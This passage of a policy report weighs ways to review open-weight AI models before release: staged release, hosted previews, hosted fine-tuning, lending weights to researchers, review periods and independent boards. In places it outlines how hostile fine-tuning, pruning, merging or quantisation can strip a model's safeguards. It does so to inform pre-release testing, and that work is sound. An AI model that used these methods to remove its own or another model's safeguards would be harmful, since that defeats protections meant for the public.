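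AI Frontiers also argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which now looks wrong for hacking. Thinking Machines points to Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

### How small steps add up

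Learning by release is most attractive when each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Under those conditions, a developer can also most easily defend publication by arguing that the marginal risk is small, and the warning from Wallace and colleagues about a series of small increases in risk matters most.

Suppose, for illustration, that every developer publishes a model only if it raises the risk from open models by no more than 5 per cent. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so after n releases at the limit, the risk is 1.05^n times its starting level. It doubles after 15 releases and is more than ten times as high after 48. With 15 such releases a year, the risk would double annually.

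The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same warning, comparing the process to slowly boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls it "a slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases by comparison with earlier ones, and considers open weights a special concern because developers cannot withdraw them. If a hosted model turns out to be a bad comparison, its developer can lower the baseline again by taking the model offline, which is impossible once the weights are published.

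Competition can make the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Two companies with such policies could each use the other's release to justify its own. Özcan and colleagues make a related criticism of gpt-oss, saying its approval rested on "a moving target". Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

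The findings of a risk study depend on what the developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and their studies differ too. Meta's control groups for Llama 3 had the internet but no language model, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. Reflection AI compared people using Beam with people using Kimi K3, so its study could show that Beam was no worse than Kimi K3 but not how much either model helped.

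Setting the intensity of review by how a model compares with its rivals has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive review for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only lighter measures for those well below them. This makes sensible use of limited reviewers, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model that counts as "well below the frontier" today may be more dangerous than any model that existed two years ago. Tse and colleagues also warn that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm a model could cause later.

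The obvious remedy is an absolute limit based on a fixed pre-AI baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, acknowledges that moving baselines can cause "risk creep", but says that fixed ones could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real difficulty, because if Moonshot has already published a dangerous model, keeping an equally dangerous American one private may prevent little harm and hurt its developer considerably.

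That is a reason to use both measures, as Wallace and colleagues recommend. If a small marginal step would take open models past the absolute limit, the developer should not use the step's small size to justify proceeding. If someone else has already passed the limit, governments need to strengthen other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, whatever the next developer decides.

Post-release scrutiny is useful here because the old models remain available. Outsiders can run the same test on a 2024 model and each of its successors to measure the total increase, which separate release reports leave out. They can then give that figure to the reviewers of the next model before its weights are public.

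## Ways to bring wider scrutiny before the weights are released

Reviewers need access to the next model while its developer can still decide not to release it. Developers have tried several ways to give more people access before release, but each leaves something untested.

| Arrangement | Who gains access | What they can test | What they cannot test | Main costs | Where developers have tried it |
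|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release by size | Everyone gets the smaller versions; chosen partners may get the largest | Anything, on the smaller versions | Abilities that only the largest version has | Months of delay; every step is irreversible | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 |
| Hosted preview | Anyone who uses the website or API | How the unmodified model behaves | Modified weights; the calculations inside the model | Servers and monitoring | Stable Diffusion, 2022; Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 2026 |
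| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers or vetted researchers | How the model behaves after more training | Direct changes to the weights | Computing; watching what people train | Thinking Machines' Tinker, though Inkling's weights came out at the same time |
| Weights lent to vetted researchers | Approved people and institutions | Almost anything an attacker could try | Whatever needs a large crowd | Vetting, contracts and the risk of a leak | GPT-2's partners, 2019; Meta's first LLaMA, 2023 |

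### GPT-2: four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b has about 78 times as many, but OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published four versions, from smallest to largest. It released a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

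Between releases, OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions. It also let four research groups study the full model before releasing it to the public. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the model's writing.

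In its November announcement, OpenAI reported that readers had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The small increase between the last two made the company more willing to release the largest version. Before that release, the outside researchers at Middlebury had shown what modified weights could do by fine-tuning GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI still released the largest version, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

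That was limited reassurance because OpenAI had mainly monitored public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Each release was also irreversible, so if the August version had proved harmful, OpenAI could only have withheld the November one.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month, while OpenAI was still withholding its model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published their own version with 1.5 billion weights, made at Brown University, in *OpenGPT-2*. A student in Munich had also planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to researchers. By November, larger models had appeared, so withholding GPT-2 offered less protection, but OpenAI completed its schedule to give the field an example of a full staged release.

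### What a hosted preview can and cannot reveal

In a hosted preview, the developer puts the model online before publishing the weights, so anyone can use it while the developer can still change it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which gave the British and American institutes time to report on the model before its weights were due.

Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, Z.ai took the unusual step of offering it anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. It quickly became popular. In August 2026, Z.ai identified itself as the developer and published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An anonymous preview shows a developer how people use a model without being influenced by its maker's reputation. It is less useful for safety review, because outsiders do not know that the weights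 will soon be public or whom to tell about a flaw.

Previews are good for finding ordinary misbehaviour, such as false answers, insecure code, needless refusals and harmful replies to cleverly worded prompts. A large crowd helps because people try different things. OpenAI could have run much of its Kaggle challenge for gpt-oss as a preview before publishing the weights, since many attacks needed only prompts.

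But users of a preview control only what they type. Let h(w, x) be the harm a model can do with weights w and input x, and let w₀ be the weights as the developer trained them. Preview users can search for the most harmful x while w stays at w₀. People who download the model can change both, so the worst case after release is at least as bad as the worst case in the preview:

max over x of h(w₀, x) ≤ max over w and x of h(w, x).

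Tse and colleagues also write that tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. The true worst behaviour can be much worse than the tests show. For example, a preview of gpt-oss would have shown that it refused to answer questions about biological threats, but would not have shown the underlying knowledge.

A preview also depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

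### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai first opened the main GLM-5.3 model to a much smaller group of selected security companies, which could use it in controlled settings. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find software vulnerabilities, and that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of that skill, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai then widened access through an API, and Tse and colleagues write that it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

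This order helped defenders somewhat. Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But two weeks is very little time to repair them, given that the fix for PHP2Shell took about ten weeks.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

A developer can let outsiders retrain a model without giving them its weights. The outsiders send training examples, the developer trains the model on its own servers, and the outsiders test the altered model through an API. They can then check for the main weakness that a preview misses, which is that a little training may remove the model's refusals or make it better at a dangerous task. The computing can be cheap, as Volkov found with Llama 3.

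Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. Users supply the data, write the training procedure and choose the loss function, which measures the errors that training should reduce. The company recommends hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights, because the provider can monitor use and cut people off. Thinking Machines acknowledges that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompts alone.

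With Inkling, this stage could not inform the decision to publish. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the model became available on Tinker and as a download at the same time. Thinking Machines was more cautious with Inkling-Small, offering a preview and promising the weights after testing. It had published them by the end of July, about two weeks later.

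A developer also has to decide what data people may train the model on. If the service blocks harmful examples, outsiders can't run the most important tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that a developer using this stage to prepare for open release would usually leave the data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing.

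That seems optimistic, because a criminal who expects the weights in a fortnight would do better to wait and train the model in private. Unrestricted fine-tuning would also give dangerous help to anyone who did come forward. A developer could avoid both problems by offering it only to vetted testers and asking them to imitate attackers.

Hosted fine-tuning does not let testers try everything people can do with a copy of the weights. People with a copy can delete parts of the model, merge it with another or store its weights at lower precision, and any of these may weaken its safeguards. They can also study its activations, which an ordinary fine-tuning service does not show.

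### Lending the weights, and the LLaMA leak

Vetted researchers who receive the weights can repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, look for hidden behaviour in the activations and try attacks that the developer never considered. But the developer must trust everyone who has a copy.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. The largest of the four had 65 billion weights. A week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta sent takedown requests.

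CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that Meta still thought its strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was in "the worst place of all", because it was still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious person who looked for it. Criminals had no reason to respect the licence that might still restrain honest researchers.

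Every extra holder makes a leak more likely, because a single careless or dishonest one is enough. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of leaking the weights during the review, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is 3.9 per cent with four holders, 39.5 per cent with 50 and 86.6 per cent with 200. Universities and companies differ in how well they protect their computers, so the real risk would not rise so smoothly. But lending weights to hundreds of people can't be much safer than publishing them, unless nearly all of those people are extremely careful. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this trade-off between wider access and the risk of a leak with GPT-2, when OpenAI had just four partners.

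A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting researchers run experiments there. Özcan and colleagues recommend such controlled environments for wider research, and would let researchers download the riskiest models only if the developer has checked their credentials. They cite dbGaP, an American collection of genetic and health data, and the UK Biobank, both of which already vet researchers and require them to protect the data they receive. They acknowledge that this needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure. Researchers may also dislike having the developer watch them search for embarrassing faults.

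Vetting also takes time. OpenAI negotiated extensively with each prospective GPT-2 partner. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once for access to several models on the same terms, similar to the practice of some genetics projects. A developer could also hide a different mark in each copy to help trace a leak, though that would not make the weights private again.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* considers some more technical arrangements, none of which is ready for reviewing a large model. In a split deployment, users run part of the model while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Exchanging data between the two parts for every word or word fragment is slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Hardware locking would restrict a model to approved machines, which smaller users may be unable to afford. Homomorphic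 encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, but current tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

### The gpt-oss delay and fixed review periods

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss a week before its planned launch. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

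The July delay was OpenAI's second postponement of the model. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* reports that the model had been due in June, but Altman delayed it then because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". Outsiders could not see how much of either delay went into safety work. OpenAI later described its tests of gpt-oss in detail, but did not say which ones it had added in July.

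A developer could commit to a fixed review period between giving reviewers a nearly final model and releasing the weights. Reviewers could arrange staff and computing power in advance, and the developer would find it harder to cut the review short when a rival released a model. The earlier calculation suggests that this time could be very valuable, but only if new reviewers use it to test the model.

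The right length for a review period depends on the tests. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some red-teaming, and perhaps for a round of fine-tuning, but hardly enough to recruit volunteers and run a laboratory study. The American government's voluntary process allows up to 30 days, though American open-weight models are exempt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says there is no standard time between stages and that substantial research into social effects can take weeks, months or years. A sensible compromise would be a short minimum period, extended if reviewers find something serious or cannot finish an essential test.

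Delaying release is also risky, because thieves may steal the weights from the developer in the meantime. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies should therefore test for dangerous capabilities before employees use a model widely, and secure the weights before building anything more powerful. It also warns that closed testing by a few selected organisations loses the benefits of openness. A company that published its test plans and explained how it would make decisions could get some outside criticism without sharing the weights.

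### Thresholds and attackers described in advance

Reviewers with good access can still disagree about what a result means, which is one reason for developers to publish their thresholds before testing. A useful threshold would specify the test, the score, the model version and what the developer will do if the model reaches that score.

Some thresholds may be too sensitive to publish, but a developer can still prove when it set them. Before testing begins, it could post a cryptographic hash of the document that contains them. The hash is a short code computed from the document, and any later change to the document would produce a different code. If OpenAI had posted a hash and shown METR the document privately, METR could have confirmed when OpenAI set its thresholds for gpt-oss.

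Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker in advance as well. His 2026 taxonomy has six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose a level for each before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial.

This would make results easier to interpret. In Zhang's terms, the two-person teams in Meta's weapons study for Llama 3 had little organisation and very little time, so their results are weak evidence of what a larger group could do in months. Two studies of the same model could also reach different conclusions only because they assumed different attackers. The taxonomy can improve the evidence for a release decision, but Zhang leaves the design of staged releases and the acceptable level of risk to others.

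Standards also have to specify how reviewers may alter the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes 16 unsolved problems, several of them about tests that involve tampering with a model. When the paper came out in March 2026, its authors knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published pre-release tests that used hostile fine-tuning. Testers do not agree on which attacks to use, and safeguards that withstand one attack can fail against another. Small choices, such as how fast the model learns from each example, can also change the results.

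A developer might report that its safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to the paper, an attack of that size may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Stating the threshold in money and skilled labour would show more clearly whether the safeguards can stop attackers.

### Reviewers the developer did not choose

A developer that chooses its own reviewers can favour friendly ones, and reviewers who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism of this one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. The board could select people with different expertise, and reviewers might be less afraid of losing future access if they publish unflattering results. Federal auditors could do a similar job.

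Such a board would have changed the gpt-oss review only if it had also set the terms, because choosing the reviewers independently would not have removed OpenAI's limits on their recommendations or its right to approve METR's account. The board would need rules on access, time and publication, and funding that developers could not withdraw after a critical report. Its reviewers could still only advise unless somebody gave them the power to delay a release.

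### When to widen access

Tse and colleagues propose a way to choose between full release, restricted release and no release. They weigh the setting in which people will use the model, the people who might misuse it, the capability an attacker could extract and society's ability to withstand the harm. The threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because publishing the weights makes them available to every kind of attacker at once.

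Models then fall into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, so the developer uses staged release, vetted access or a hosted service.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable danger, so the developer suspends the release and reassesses it.

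They also recommend giving auditors full access to the weights and internal calculations, and repeating the relevant tests after any material change to the training, tools or form of release. Retesting would guard against a mismatch like the one between the ranked and released versions of Llama 4.

The weak point is how a developer assigns a zone. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement, which METR found hard to check at OpenAI. Society's resilience is particularly difficult to measure when anyone in the world can download the model. One country may screen orders for synthetic DNA while its neighbour does not, and the developer cannot release the weights only in the first.

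A stricter protocol would adapt responsible disclosure, the custom of reporting a software flaw privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing it:

1. Evaluators test the model with everything its future users could have, including fine-tuning, outside tools and help from the best closed models.
2. They report any serious new danger to the government or to those who would have to defend against it.
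3. Defenders prepare, for example by improving phishing filters or making DNA companies screen their orders.
4. The developer publishes the weights once an independent body judges the defences adequate.

In computer security, the person who finds a flaw often sets a deadline, such as 90 days, and publishes the flaw when the deadline passes. This protocol would have no deadline. A harmless model could be released right after testing, while a model that enabled an attack with no workable defence would never be released. Advocates and critics of open weights could agree to this rule even if they disagreed about how dangerous future models will be.

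But without a deadline, the organisations that need better defences have less reason to hurry. A government might have to fine those that do nothing, or their negligence could keep the developer waiting indefinitely. The protocol also needs a body that both sides trust to certify the defences. A model that is harmless alongside today's best closed model may be dangerous alongside next year's, and by then its weights will be public.

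### Small developers and releases from other countries

Large companies can afford reviews more easily than small developers can. If every release needed a board, outside testers and several weeks of waiting, universities and start-ups might stop publishing models, leaving only the large companies that open release was meant to challenge.

The usual reply is to base the requirements on capability, as Tse and colleagues do, so that the heaviest ones fall on models near the frontier in dangerous areas. A company that trains such a model can usually afford some testing. Exempting companies just because they are small would be a mistake because, as METR warned, a biology start-up could retrain someone else's model into a more dangerous one.

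Capability-based rules still require someone to measure capability. A simple screening test could spare most developers the full review if it caught the dangerous models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record how effective and how burdensome each test is, so that a regulator can choose the lighter of two equally effective ones. The paper treats this as an unsolved research problem, so regulators do not yet have a list of low-burden tests.

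Differences between countries' rules are harder to deal with, because a developer can move its release to a country without the rule, or a foreign rival can publish something similar. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the risk Anthropic had flagged, so the two models may not have been equally risky, but nobody had applied the same standard to both.

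Özcan and colleagues want national AI institutes to agree on common tests. Hosting sites could also require evidence of review before carrying a powerful model, wherever its developer is based. That would make unreviewed models harder to find and less attractive to ordinary companies, though people could still share the files by other means.

The GLM-5.3 delay is some evidence that foreign developers will not always ignore such standards. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI wrote the November framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not an independent observer. The delay was also voluntary and short.

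A national rule helps most when the model under review is much more capable than any model people can already download. In that case, no comparable foreign model is available yet, so even a few weeks of review give defenders time to prepare.
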